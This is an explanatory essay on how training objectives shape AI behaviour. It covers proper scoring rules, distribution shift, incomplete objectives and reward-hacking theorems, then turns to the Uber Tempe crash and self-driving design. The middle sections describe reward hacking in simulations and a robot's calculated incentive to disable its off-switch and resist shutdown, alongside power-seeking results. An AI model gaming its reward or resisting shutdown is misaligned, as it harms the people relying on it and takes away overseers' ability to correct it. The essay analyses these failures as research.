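The loss determines whether training encourages a predictor to output true probabilities. Statisticians call a loss a *strictly proper scoring rule* if the true probability gives a lower expected loss than any other output. The squared loss has this property, and so does the log loss, which most classifiers use. The log loss is −log q if the event happens and −log(1 − q) if it does not, where q is the predicted probability. If the true probability is p, the expected log loss is lowest when p/q = (1 − p)/(1 − q), so q = p.

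Some reasonable-looking losses reward a forecaster for misreporting probabilities. Suppose the loss is the distance between the prediction and the outcome, counting rain as 1 and no rain as 0, and the true chance of rain is 30 percent. A forecaster who honestly predicts 0.3 has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.7 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42, while one who predicts 0 has an expected loss of 0.3. Training with this loss would push every probability below one half down to 0 and every probability above it up to 1.

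The case for proper scoring rules assumes that the forecast cannot affect the outcome. If publishing the forecast changed p, a predictor could also reduce its loss by making the outcome more certain, because the p(1 − p) term in the expected squared loss would shrink. The most honest forecast would then not always score best.

### Unfamiliar data

Even a proper scoring rule rewards probabilities that are right for the training data, and those may be wrong elsewhere. Suppose a network is trained at a hospital where half of all scans show pneumonia. When it outputs 0.93 there, the odds of pneumonia are 93 to 7, or about 13 to 1. The network is then installed at a clinic where only 5 percent of scans show pneumonia, so the odds before anyone looks at a scan are 1 to 19 instead of 1 to 1. If the disease looks the same in both places, the odds for a scan with that output are about 13 to 19, so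 the patient has a 41 percent chance of pneumonia, although the network still outputs 0.93.

Researchers call such a mismatch between training data and later data *distribution shift*. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) notes that it is a frequent problem when a medical imaging system moves from a university hospital to one that treats mostly veterans or people from rural areas. Training keeps the overall error low by favouring accuracy on common cases over cases that are rare in the training data, so errors increase where those rare cases are more common.

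A network can also learn a pattern that holds only in its training data. The National Academies describe a system that was built to tell bears from dogs and relied on snow in the background as evidence of a bear. This would have improved its accuracy on photographs from the same collection as its training data.

The hardest inputs are those that somebody has altered on purpose. RobustBench, a standard benchmark, measures how often image classifiers still label an image correctly after an attacker makes small changes to it. As of 2025, according to the National Academies, researchers had not raised this rate much above 70 percent. Classifiers that are highly accurate on ordinary images can therefore still have serious weaknesses. Because the benchmark tests worst cases, the figure doesn't measure how often fog or an unusual vehicle would cause an error.

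Ideally, a module would flag unfamiliar inputs. Engineers build novelty detectors to do this by comparing a network's internal representation of a new object with its representations of known ones. But networks tend to represent only what their training task required. For example, a network trained to tell cars from lorries might represent little besides size and shape. It would then represent a burning car almost the same way as any other car, and the detector would miss the fire. Training on more varied data helps, but the National Academies see no guarantee that it will cover every way a new object could differ.

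### Accurate predictions or good decisions?

People who will use a predictor to make decisions might train it for that purpose from the start. The traditional approach, *predict, then optimise*, trains the predictor to be accurate, then passes its output to a decision rule that takes account of losses. *Decision-focused learning* includes the decision in training. The program predicts, works out which action the decision rule would take, and compares the loss from that action with the loss from the best action in hindsight. It then adjusts the predictor to reduce the difference.

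The argument for decision-focused learning is strongest when the predictor is too simple to get everything right. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 clear chest scans, 1,000 with a faint shadow and 1,000 with a dense shadow. Pneumonia is present in 0.1 percent of the clear scans, 3 percent of the faint ones and 60 percent of the dense ones. Treating a healthy patient incurs a loss of 1 and missing a case incurs a loss of 99, so the hospital should treat anyone whose probability of pneumonia is above 1 percent, which here means everyone with a shadow.

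Now suppose the predictor can distinguish only two groups. Training for accuracy puts the clear and faint scans together, because 3 percent is much closer to 0.1 percent than to 60 percent. The combined group has a probability of 1.55 percent, so the hospital treats all 3,000 patients. Training for decisions instead puts the faint and dense scans together, since the hospital should treat both. The table shows the total harm under each grouping, both now and if a missed case became no worse than a false alarm.

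| Scans grouped together | Missed case costs 99 | Missed case costs 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear and faint | 2,369 | 431 |
| Faint and dense | 1,469 | 631 |

The decision-focused predictor is much better under the costs it was trained for, but worse under the new ones because it no longer distinguishes a 3 percent risk from a 60 percent risk. Anyone who changes the costs has to retrain it. A predictor that could distinguish all three kinds of scan would have led to the best decisions under both sets of costs, even with no information about costs in its training.

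Modern networks are far more flexible than this, and Autor and colleagues found that bringing costs into their training can backfire. They did not test full decision-focused learning, with a decision rule inside the training loop, but a simpler and very common method that multiplies the loss on the important class. In their main experiment, errors on pneumonia counted 99 times as much as errors on other classes. They compared this with a network that they trained without weights, whose probabilities they adjusted afterwards. With two classes and a weight of 99, the adjustment turns a probability q into

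99q / (99q + 1 − q).

They then scored both networks on the weighted loss, which only the weighted network had been trained to minimise. The unweighted network's loss averaged 0.749 over five runs, 7 percent lower than the weighted network's 0.805, and even its worst run had a lower loss than the weighted network's best.

The formula helps explain why. A 1 percent chance of pneumonia becomes 50 percent, a 30 percent chance becomes 97.7 percent and a 90 percent chance becomes 99.9 percent. Because the last two outputs are both close to 100 percent, learning to tell those cases apart hardly reduces the loss. Training adjusts a network according to how much each change would reduce the loss, so it does little to improve the distinction. The weights reward the network correctly for its choice of answer but reward it less for learning about X-rays.

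The effect on decisions was smaller. Autor and colleagues also used the same weights to measure how useful the classifications were. For pneumonia, the score rose from 0.292 to 0.309, but for enlarged hearts and for infiltration, a cloudiness in the lung, the two methods tied on average. They repeated the experiment on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, with extra weight on cats. The unweighted network reduced the weighted loss by 27 percent but improved the classifications by only 0.1 percent, because its probabilities, though considerably better, mostly led to the same choices.

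Autor and colleagues acknowledge that weighted losses have improved performance on benchmark datasets, which is one reason engineers use them so widely. In their calculations, weighting strengthens the incentive to learn at extreme probabilities, so it might work better on tasks where early learning is very easy. It seems sensible to train a flexible network for accuracy, especially if the costs may change. Decision-focused training seems worth considering when the predictor is crude and the decision is settled.

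The choice also affects what the output means. Autor and colleagues prove that when a network minimises a loss weighted by people's utilities, its best output for each class is the expected utility of choosing that class, divided by the total for all the classes. With a weight of 99, an output of 50 percent means that the patient has a 1 percent chance of pneumonia, and that treating and not treating are equally good. By the path test, the network still plays the perception role, because its output cannot change the labels on old X-rays. But the designer's objective is now inside the predictor, as it is in a value function. A doctor who reads an output of 97.7 percent as a probability will greatly overestimate the patient's risk, which is 30 percent.

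### Correcting a faulty predictor

Google could delete a label, and Obermeyer and colleagues could replace a target, without interference from the software. Training does not reward such systems for resisting changes. The score compares each output with a label already in a file, so an output cannot affect the score by influencing the engineers' decision to change the system. A classifier with a bad cost matrix is as easy to retrain as one with a good matrix.

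A machine that pursues a fixed objective through its actions may be harder to correct, because preventing the correction is a way of scoring well on the faulty objective. Russell gives the example of a robot whose objective is to fetch coffee. It has an incentive to disable its off-switch because "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead". Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) reports his prediction that robots in pursuit of a reward will try to stop people from switching them off.

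When a fault in a perception module lasts for years, it is usually because nobody has noticed it. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone independent had evaluated it. The review *Augmentation or erosion* (2026) describes an outside check on 38,455 hospital stays, in which the program missed two thirds of sepsis cases and about 88 percent of its alerts were false. Clinicians saw the alerts one patient at a time, so they could not judge how well the program worked across all their patients.

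## What goes wrong when a decision module is given the wrong objective?

A faulty objective can do more damage in a decision module than in a perception module. The perception module gives bad reports, but the decision module searches for actions that score well, and the fault helps determine which actions those are. As Russell warns, people rarely write down everything they care about. A machine that optimises the objective will sacrifice whatever they left out for even a small gain in its score, and a more capable machine finds more ways to do so.

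### King Midas and the missing terms

In 1960 the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that people who cannot interfere effectively with a running machine had better be sure that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want. Russell makes the same point with King Midas, whose wish for a golden touch made no exception for his food or his family. A weaker spell that turned only one object in a thousand to gold would have made him rich and still allowed him to eat.

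*Artificial Intelligence and the King Midas Problem* (Conn, 2016) gives a domestic example. Someone who has forgotten to buy meat asks a household robot for a high-protein dinner, and the robot cooks the cat. Its objective covers nutrition but not the owner's affection for the cat, so it scores the cat only as a source of protein. A robot that could only heat up ready meals would have done no harm with the same objective.

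Eckersley (2019) argues in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* that for some decisions there may be no satisfactory objective, however long people make it. He uses proofs by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius about how to rank possible populations. This question arises for any program that allocates medical resources, because its decisions affect who lives and how well.

In outline, one of the proofs starts with a population whose members all have excellent lives. The first change makes them slightly happier and adds a great many people whose lives are barely worth living. Most people would say that this makes things no worse. The second change puts everyone at the same level, slightly above that of the added people. If enough people were added, this also seems no worse, because it removes the inequality. The third change makes everyone a little happier, which is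 plainly an improvement. The last population therefore ranks above the first, although everyone in it has a life barely worth living, and most people would reject that conclusion. An objective gives every outcome a number, so it has to violate at least one of these judgments.

### When does an incomplete objective have to end badly?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) turned the Midas argument into a theorem in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. In a simple example of the idea, a town has a budget of 100 to divide between roads, x, and schools, y. The true value of a division to the residents is ln x + ln y, so each extra unit of spending on either is worth less than the one before. The town hands the budget to a machine whose objective counts only x. At the start, the town is spending 10 on each and has the other 80 in the bank.

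| Roads (x) | Schools (y) | Machine's score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.61 |
| 90 | 10 | 90 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 99 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 99.9 | 2.30 |
| 99.999 | 0.001 | 99.999 | −2.30 |

At first the machine can build roads with money from the bank, and the residents gain. After (90, 10), every further unit of roads has to come from the schools. The next unit of roads is worth about 1/90 to the residents, while the unit of schools it replaces was worth about 1/10. By (99, 1) the residents are slightly worse off than at the start, and the value has no lower limit as y goes to zero. Anyone who judged the machine by its first 80 units of spending would have concluded that the objective was good. The machine never reaches the best division, 50 each, which has a value of 7.82.

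In the general model, L attributes describe the world, and the world's true value to the person is continuous and rises with each attribute. Limited resources rule out some combinations of attributes, and no attribute can fall below a fixed floor. The machine's objective includes only some of the attributes, and the machine eventually pushes that objective as high as the resources allow. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the world settles into a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its floor, because the machine could otherwise trade some of that attribute for more of one its objective includes.

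That need not be a disaster, since the floor might be acceptable. Their main theorem gives a condition under which it is one, namely that for every level of value u, the feasible states worth at least u form a *compact* set. Roughly, this means that changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or worse than u. If the condition holds, optimising any incomplete objective eventually brings the true value down to u or below, for any u, however low, provided that an omitted attribute has a low enough floor. Conversely, if the condition fails, a machine can push some incomplete objective to its limit while the true value keeps returning to an acceptable level.

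The town's example satisfies the compactness condition, but it only illustrates the theorem, which assumes a value function that is also defined for negative amounts. The example goes wrong because of diminishing returns. If the residents valued x + y instead, moving money from schools to roads would leave the total at 100. Floors matter just as much. A law that kept school spending at 10 or more would stop the machine at (90, 10), its best point under that law. The theorem therefore shows that an incomplete objective leads to ruin when the omitted things can fall a very long way, the trade-offs get steadily worse and nobody intervenes, whichever optimisation algorithm is used. It does not show that every incomplete objective leads to ruin.

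Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also apply the model to a content feed with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true value is the sum of the four, and a limit on the sum of their squares represents people's finite attention. The total value ends up lower than it was at the start, whichever two attributes the designers reward.

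They suggest two remedies, and both work in the town. The first is to require the machine to leave everything outside its objective unchanged, which again stops it at (90, 10). This is hard in practice because the engineers would need a way to protect things they have not listed. The second is to keep changing the objective. At (90, 10), another unit is worth far more to the schools than to the roads, so the residents should tell the machine to count y instead, and stop it when the two are equal.

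Changing the objective works only under further assumptions. If people know only that the machine raises its score, they get the best guaranteed outcome by switching it off immediately, since it might destroy a lot of something valuable for a tiny gain. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume that the machine is efficient, meaning that it gives up attributes left out of its objective only to gain attributes the objective includes. They also assume that it changes the world slowly enough for people to react and doesn't interfere when they change its objective.

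### How close must a proxy be?

An engineer might hope to avoid all this with a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for the true objective, that is close enough. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked how close is close enough. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the stated objective in a way the designer did not want. They call a proxy and a true reward *hackable* if there are two policies A and B such that

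J_proxy(A) > J_proxy(B) but J_true(A) < J_true(B),

where J is the expected total reward. A switch from B to A would then look like an improvement and be the opposite.

Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. If each clean room is truly worth 1, a proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is safe, because a set of rooms with a higher proxy score never has a lower true value. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because cleaning the attic alone scores higher than cleaning the other two rooms, which is worth more. Rounding the values can also make a proxy hackable. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are truly worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a proxy that gives each of them 1 is safe. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy is hackable, because it ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen alone.

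Even the safe proxies are safe only if each policy either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose the robot can also choose at random, and the proxy counts only the attic and the bedroom. Policy A cleans only the attic, half the time, so it scores 0.5 on both the proxy and the true objective. Policy B always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 40 percent of the time, so it scores 0.4 on the proxy but 1.4 on the true objective. The proxy ranks A above B even though B is better, so it is hackable for this larger set of policies, although it was safe for the original eight.

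Skalse and colleagues prove that almost any proxy can be hacked if the set of policies has volume, meaning that it contains some policy the machine could vary slightly in every direction. The only exceptions are proxies that give every policy the same score and proxies that rank all policies exactly as the true reward does. The proof relies on expected reward being a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each state. When two linear functions slope in different directions, some small step raises one and lowers the other. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal on the proxy doesn't help, because that set still has volume.

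For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that some imperfect but safe proxy exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) makes a small repair to their theorem by pointing out a missing condition. If there are only two policies, a proxy that ranks one above the other either agrees with the true reward or reverses it, so no proxy is both imperfect and safe. The same is true whenever the policies' visit counts, which measure how often they take each action in each state, lie on a single line.

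The larger contribution of that 2026 work is to extend the result from rewards to world models. A wrong model is *exploitable* if it ranks two policies in the opposite order from how they perform in reality. On any set of policies with volume, every imperfect model is exploitable unless it preserves the whole ranking or rates all policies equally. A finite list of policies no longer guarantees safety, because a policy's value depends linearly on the reward but not on the world model. A machine with a flawless objective can therefore still choose badly because of errors in a module used only for perception. However, under a looser definition that ignores small reversals, planners can avoid exploitation by not looking too far ahead.

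One reversed pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even if training would never come across it. Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict, because it counts a policy that does badly on the proxy but extremely well on the true objective. They note that a robot learning to wash dishes is very unlikely to stumble on a solution to climate change. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) also observes that hackability doesn't measure the size of the loss. By Skalse and colleagues' definition, the town's machine had a hackable objective even while everyone was gaining from it.

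*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. It starts from a base policy, such as ordinary human driving, and considers proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Optimising such a proxy counts as reward hacking if it earns less true reward than the base policy. If we treat the town's starting point as the base policy, the machine is reward hacking only once school spending drops below about 1.01. Engineers can sometimes rule out hacking in this weaker sense. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves that they can do so for a proxy repaired with human feedback, and *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) proposes training a policy against the whole set of proxies that correlate well enough with the true reward.

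Closeness alone, though, does not make a proxy safe to optimise. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) proves that for every value function and every degree of closeness short of perfection, as the paper defines it, some proxy is that close and still catastrophic to optimise. The proof constructs one by adding a thin spike to the true value function at the worst possible state. Randomly sampling states will almost never reveal the spike because it is so thin, but an optimiser that keeps looking for higher scores will eventually reach it. The proof does not show how often engineers would produce such a proxy by accident.

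### The incentive to avoid shutdown

All of these remedies assume that people can stop the machine and change its objective. Suppose a robot earns 100 for completing a task and nothing if someone switches it off first, which has a 5 percent chance of happening. Disabling the switch costs it 1, for the time this takes. If it leaves the switch alone, its expected reward is 0.95 × 100 = 95. If it disables the switch, its reward is 99. In general, with a reward V, a probability p of shutdown and a cost c of preventing it, disabling the switch pays whenever

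p × V > c.

Almost any fixed objective creates this incentive, because the incentive doesn't depend on the task. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), an article based on his book, Russell uses this point to answer the common suggestion that people can always switch a dangerous machine off. He argues that a superintelligent machine would have foreseen that possibility and prevented it. He compares the suggestion to saying that anyone can beat AlphaGo, the champion Go program, by putting stones on the right squares.

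The incentive arises only if the machine has some action that affects the switch, and either its planning or its training takes account of what that action does. A program that only places stones on a simulated board has no such action. The designer could also reward the machine for being switched off, but if the reward is too small, the incentive to disable the switch remains, and if it is too large, the machine has an incentive to get itself switched off. Russell proposes making the machine uncertain about its objective, so that a person reaching for the switch counts as evidence that the machine is about to do something wrong.

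Steven Pinker, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, both doubt that machines would resist people unless somebody designed them to. As Russell quotes them, Pinker thinks that stories of robots taking over project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence, and LeCun says that machines will have no instinct for self-preservation unless engineers build one in. Russell replies that engineers don't need to, because staying in operation is a subgoal of whatever objective they give the machine. The calculation above supports him, since it contains no term for fear or ambition. But it concerns a machine that calculates and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, and whether any particular system does this has to be shown separately.

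Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general theorems in 2021. Skalse and colleagues summarise them as showing that optimal policies tend to seek power in most environments and for most reward functions, where power means roughly the ability to achieve many different goals. To see roughly why, suppose a machine can either accept shutdown, which is one final state, or stay on and choose any of three others. If the four states get their rewards at random, each is equally likely to have the highest. Staying on is therefore optimal for three quarters of the possible reward functions. If the machine could choose from 99 other states instead of three, staying on would be optimal for 99 percent of reward functions.

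The theorems are about optimal policies, so they do not establish that a policy produced by real training, which is rarely optimal, will seek power. They also weight all reward functions equally, whereas engineers choose theirs for a purpose. Skalse and colleagues note an earlier result that any desired behaviour, including behaviour that avoids power, is in principle optimal under some reward function. They add that nobody has rigorously established that power-seeking makes even a slight error in the reward potentially catastrophic. Still, the theorems shift the burden of argument to the designer, who should not assume that a reward picked without thinking about shutdown will be one of the exceptions.

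### Experiments in simulated worlds

Simulations let engineers see what optimisers do with a bad objective without harming anyone. In the 1990s, the computer graphics researcher Karl Sims evolved virtual creatures by letting the fittest reproduce. In 80,000 Hours' *The flaws that make today's AI architecture unsafe*, Russell says from memory that Sims measured fitness by the top speed of a creature's centre of mass. Evolution produced enormously tall trees that fell over, rather than the cheetah-like creatures one would expect.

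If a rigid tower of height h topples from rest, its centre of mass is moving at ½√(3gh) when it lands, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. This speed is about 17 metres per second for a 40-metre tower and 34 metres per second, faster than a cheetah, for a 160-metre tower. Growing taller therefore always increases the speed, and the objective did not require the creature to travel anywhere.

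Skalse and colleagues collect other cases. A boat in a racing game circled to pick up bonus items instead of racing. Researchers who tried to evolve an electronic oscillator got a circuit that picked up radio signals from nearby computers. A simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object put its hand between the object and the camera, and the learned model that supplied its reward wrongly rewarded it. These anecdotes show that optimisers find solutions their designers did not think of, but people collect them because they are funny, so they don't show how common the problem is.

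Alexander Pan and colleagues tested this more systematically in 2022 by writing deliberately faulty rewards for several simulated environments. Optimising these rewards led to reward hacking in five of nine settings. Some of the rewards gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some measured a concept by the wrong quantity, and some measured the right quantity over too small an area or too short a time. More capable agents often earned more of the faulty reward and less of the true one. In some cases the true reward rose with the faulty one as agents became more capable and then suddenly collapsed, so an engineer who had tested only the weaker agents would have had no warning.

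That experiment used small agents and deliberately faulty rewards. A theorem in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) explains part of the pattern. It covers a family of methods in which a single setting controls how strongly the system optimises the proxy. Under fairly general conditions, as that setting is turned up, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or changes direction exactly once. If the true reward has risen and then begun to fall, optimising the proxy harder will not bring it back up. The town's budget behaves the same way, with its turning point at (90, 10).

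A faulty reward can also do damage without leading to hacking. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), which classifies errors in the proxy by their effect on training, shows that a bad output can slow training even when its score is too low to make it the final choice. A middling score can be enough if the system already produces that output more often than the best one.

### Can engineers test and correct their way out?

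Pinker's main objection is that engineers will deal with these problems as they deal with others, by testing a product and fixing its faults. He says that in advanced societies a "culture of safety" ensures that they do so before serious harm occurs. On this view, nobody would give great power to a machine with an objective as crude as Midas's wish.

Russell replies that a culture of safety consists of people pointing out how things could fail, so having one is no reason for them to stop. On 80,000 Hours he compares Pinker's position to coming across a terrible accident and not calling an ambulance because someone else will. He also doubts the safety record, which includes Chernobyl and Fukushima. Such failures can also set back the technology itself. Russell writes that between 1991 and 2010 the world added nuclear capacity at about a tenth of the rate just before Chernobyl.

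Rohin Shah, then a doctoral student at Russell's research centre, made a stronger version of the objection. He argued that if AI improves gradually, researchers will see early failures in weak systems and correct their root causes. Russell mostly agreed, and described himself as generally optimistic. But he pointed out that people do not always fix the problems they notice, and gave social media recommendation systems as an example. He thought it might take a middle-sized catastrophe to bring about rules like those on who may build a bridge.

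The mathematical results partly support both sides. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy is the testing and correcting that Pinker has in mind, and it works under their assumptions. Skalse and colleagues report that, as of 2022, engineers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice with some care. Correction fails if the machine changes the world faster than people can respond, if the true reward collapses without warning, or if the machine can interfere with the correction. Each of these becomes more likely as machines become more capable, so success with weak systems is only limited evidence about strong ones.

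The roboticist Rodney Brooks objects that a program clever enough to subvert human society in pursuit of its goals would have to understand that it was causing problems for people. Russell accepts that it might understand this. But if the objective leaves those problems out, understanding them does not change which action scores best. He gives the example of a self-driving car, which will not start refusing to go to addresses divisible by 17 just because it has become a better driver.

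### Is it enough to limit what the machine can do?

Another answer is to leave the objective alone and restrict the machine's actions. A thermostat with a bad objective can make a room uncomfortable, but it can do little else. Russell agrees in principle, since he accepts the standard model where people can specify everything relevant within the machine's scope of action. The theorems also support this approach. A floor under school spending makes the town's faulty objective harmless, and a short list of permitted policies can make an imperfect proxy safe. Skalse and colleagues conclude that preventing reward hacking requires limiting the possible policies, limiting the amount of optimisation, or not optimising rewards at all.

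Russell replies that a narrow set of actions can still have a wide effect. A recommendation system can only choose what to show someone next, and he describes such algorithms as too stupid to know that human beings exist. But they make that choice for billions of people, for hours every day. Eckersley makes a similar point about decision-support programs in hospitals and courts. Each decision is small, but a long chain of them can violate principles that nobody would have agreed to give up.

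Restricting a system's actions also reduces its economic benefits. Russell estimates that machines able to do anything people can do might raise world income almost tenfold, but only with a very wide scope of action. A company that keeps its system to a short list of approved actions gives up some of that gain, and its competitors may not accept the same limits.

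## Is a self-driving car safer when perception and decision are kept apart?

A self-driving car can only steer, accelerate and brake, and each of these can kill someone, so engineers cannot make it safe by giving it fewer actions. They have argued instead about its internal design, particularly whether one part should identify what is on the road and another should decide what to do.

### Two designs

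In a *modular* car, separate programs pass results to one another. Perception modules turn camera images and other sensor readings into a list of objects, ideally with a probability for each label. A prediction module estimates where each object will go. A planner compares possible paths for the car using a written cost function, with terms for collisions, delay and discomfort. A controller then turns the path with the lowest cost into steering and braking. The National Academies describe a typical design with eight computer-vision components in its perception subsystem.

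In an *end-to-end* car, one network maps camera images to steering and braking. Nobody writes a list of object types or a penalty for crossing a white line, but training still needs a loss function, such as the difference between the network's steering and a human driver's. The British company Wayve trains a single network for the whole driving task, according to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*. McKinsey's *Reinventing autonomous driving in the age of generative AI* describes hybrid cars, in which a learned system does most of the driving and hand-written rules act as safeguards.

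### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's software was driving, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The accident report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), uses the car's own records to describe the last seconds before the crash.

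| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Label for the woman | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | 45 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 45 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 45 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 45 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | 45 | Bicycle | Stationary |
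| 2.5 | 45 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | 44 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | 43 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

With 1.5 seconds left before impact, the software planned to steer around the woman. By 1.2 seconds that was no longer possible, and the software registered an emergency. It then held off braking for one second. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alarm and began to slow the car gradually. The operator took the wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

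The operator had been streaming a video on her phone and had looked down for five of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and Uber's weak safety management as a contributing cause. The agency estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

### What did each part get wrong?

The sensors detected the woman in time, but the perception software never identified her as a pedestrian. Its categories were vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist and "other", and a person walking beside a bicycle doesn't fit neatly into any of them, which may partly explain the error.

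The software kept detecting where she was, so a wrong label need not have been fatal. But whenever the label changed, Uber's prediction rules excluded her earlier positions, which were the evidence that she was moving across the road. The software then treated her as stationary or, once it had classified her as a vehicle or a bicycle for long enough, as travelling along her lane. Even if it had correctly labelled her a pedestrian, the rules would not have assigned her the goal of crossing, because she was away from a crosswalk. The software could still have used her movement to predict that she would cross if the label had stayed the same. Uber had reason to expect pedestrians to cross away from crosswalks, since its fleet had driven that route about 50,000 times and its training prepared operators for jaywalkers.

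Path predictions describe the world, so these rules belong to perception even though engineers wrote them by hand. The decision rules came afterwards, and in them Uber defined an emergency as a situation that required braking harder than 7 m/s², about 70 percent of the acceleration due to gravity, or changing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, the software suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber wanted to avoid violent braking for false alarms and relied on the operator to deal with real emergencies, but the software did not alert her when the one-second delay began.

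After that second, the software would brake as hard as its limits allowed if this could still prevent the collision. Otherwise it would slow down gradually, which makes sense only if hitting someone at 39 mph is no worse than hitting them at 20 mph.

A rough calculation from the recorded speeds helps separate the failure of perception from the failure of decision. With 2.5 seconds left, the car was about 48 metres from the point of impact and needed about 42 metres to stop within Uber's braking limits. A correct prediction at that moment would therefore have let it stop in time, even under the old decision rules. With 1.2 seconds left, it had about 22 metres and could not have stopped in time. But if it had started braking at once, with the same 7 m/s² maximum but the faster build-up that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph. Better decision rules could therefore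 have made the crash much less severe without any improvement in perception.

The changing labels were also a reason for caution. The National Academies advise that a car that cannot identify an object should act cautiously, for example by slowing down while its sensors get a better view, and should give a wide margin to anything unfamiliar that appears able to move. The Uber car held about 45 mph while its software repeatedly changed its label for the woman. Under the expected-cost rule for braking, a planner given the uncertainty in those labels could have had reason to slow down several seconds earlier.

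The car, a Volvo, also had its own automatic emergency braking. Uber disabled it whenever Uber's software was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the woman's movements with its system on. The car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three, though the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

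Investigators could tell these failures apart because the system separately recorded the object's label, the object's predicted path and the car's plan. Uber could then fix them one at a time. It changed the software to keep an object's past positions when the label changed, allow for jaywalkers, brake without the one-second delay, and brake even when that could only soften a crash. It also left Volvo's system on. In Uber's own simulation of the crash, later software recognised the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision.

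An end-to-end network would have left a record of images and steering commands. Engineers could replay the images and alter them to see what changed the steering, but no entry would show the network mistaking a pedestrian for a bicycle. But the modular design contributed to this crash, because a hand-written rule between two modules discarded the woman's earlier positions.

### The case for a single network

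Supporters of end-to-end training think this kind of loss is hard to avoid when people design the interfaces. A planner might receive a box labelled "pedestrian, 1.4 metres per second, heading east", with nothing to show that the person is looking at a phone. If the engineers did not foresee that the phone would matter, the planner cannot use that information, even if the camera recorded it clearly.

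Errors also compound across modules. If detection, tracking and prediction each succeed in 99 percent of difficult cases, their errors are independent, and the planner needs all three, then it gets what it needs in about 97 percent of those cases (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99). This estimate is pessimistic for brief errors, because modules can recover when the next camera frame is clearer. It is less pessimistic for an error that makes the next module discard information, as in Tempe.

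End-to-end training deals with both problems by using driving errors to adjust every layer of the network, including those nearest the camera, so the early layers can learn to keep information that helps the later ones. This is decision-focused learning applied to the whole car. As with other decision-focused learning, if engineers change the penalties for different outcomes, they have to retrain the perception as well.

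Tesla's head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, has given another reason. Understanding AI quotes him as saying that Tesla used a modular approach because it was easier to debug, but found that "codifying human values was really difficult". Engineers writing a planner's cost function have to specify, for instance, how long the car should wait behind a parked van before crossing the centre line, and how much worse it is to alarm a cyclist than to delay a passenger. Tesla replaced its old code with an end-to-end network. Teslarati's *Tesla VP explains why end-to-end AI is the future of self-driving* reports his claim that such a network can learn subtle value judgements from examples of real driving.

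This is very close to Russell's complaint about the standard model, that people cannot write down everything they care about, but he draws a different conclusion.

### Looking ahead instead of copying

Russell and Woodson (2020) discussed self-driving cars in an interview for the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute. Russell began with how reliable a car has to be. A good taxi driver who works eight hours a day for ten years should get through about 100 million seconds of driving without a serious accident. A car that made one serious mistake every million seconds would have an accident about once a month if it drove eight hours a day. Russell thought people would want a machine to be ten times as reliable as the professional driver.

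At that level, he argued, the unexpected cases matter most, and training a system to imitate the human drivers in its data will not cover them. People can handle a situation they have never met because they know what they want, which includes not killing anyone, and roughly what the pedals and steering wheel will do. A system trained only on examples of inputs and outputs has neither the goals nor this knowledge. His example of a better approach was the chess program, which soon reaches positions that nobody has played before. It works out where each possible move would lead and chooses the one with the best result. He said that Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, was right to do the same with driving.

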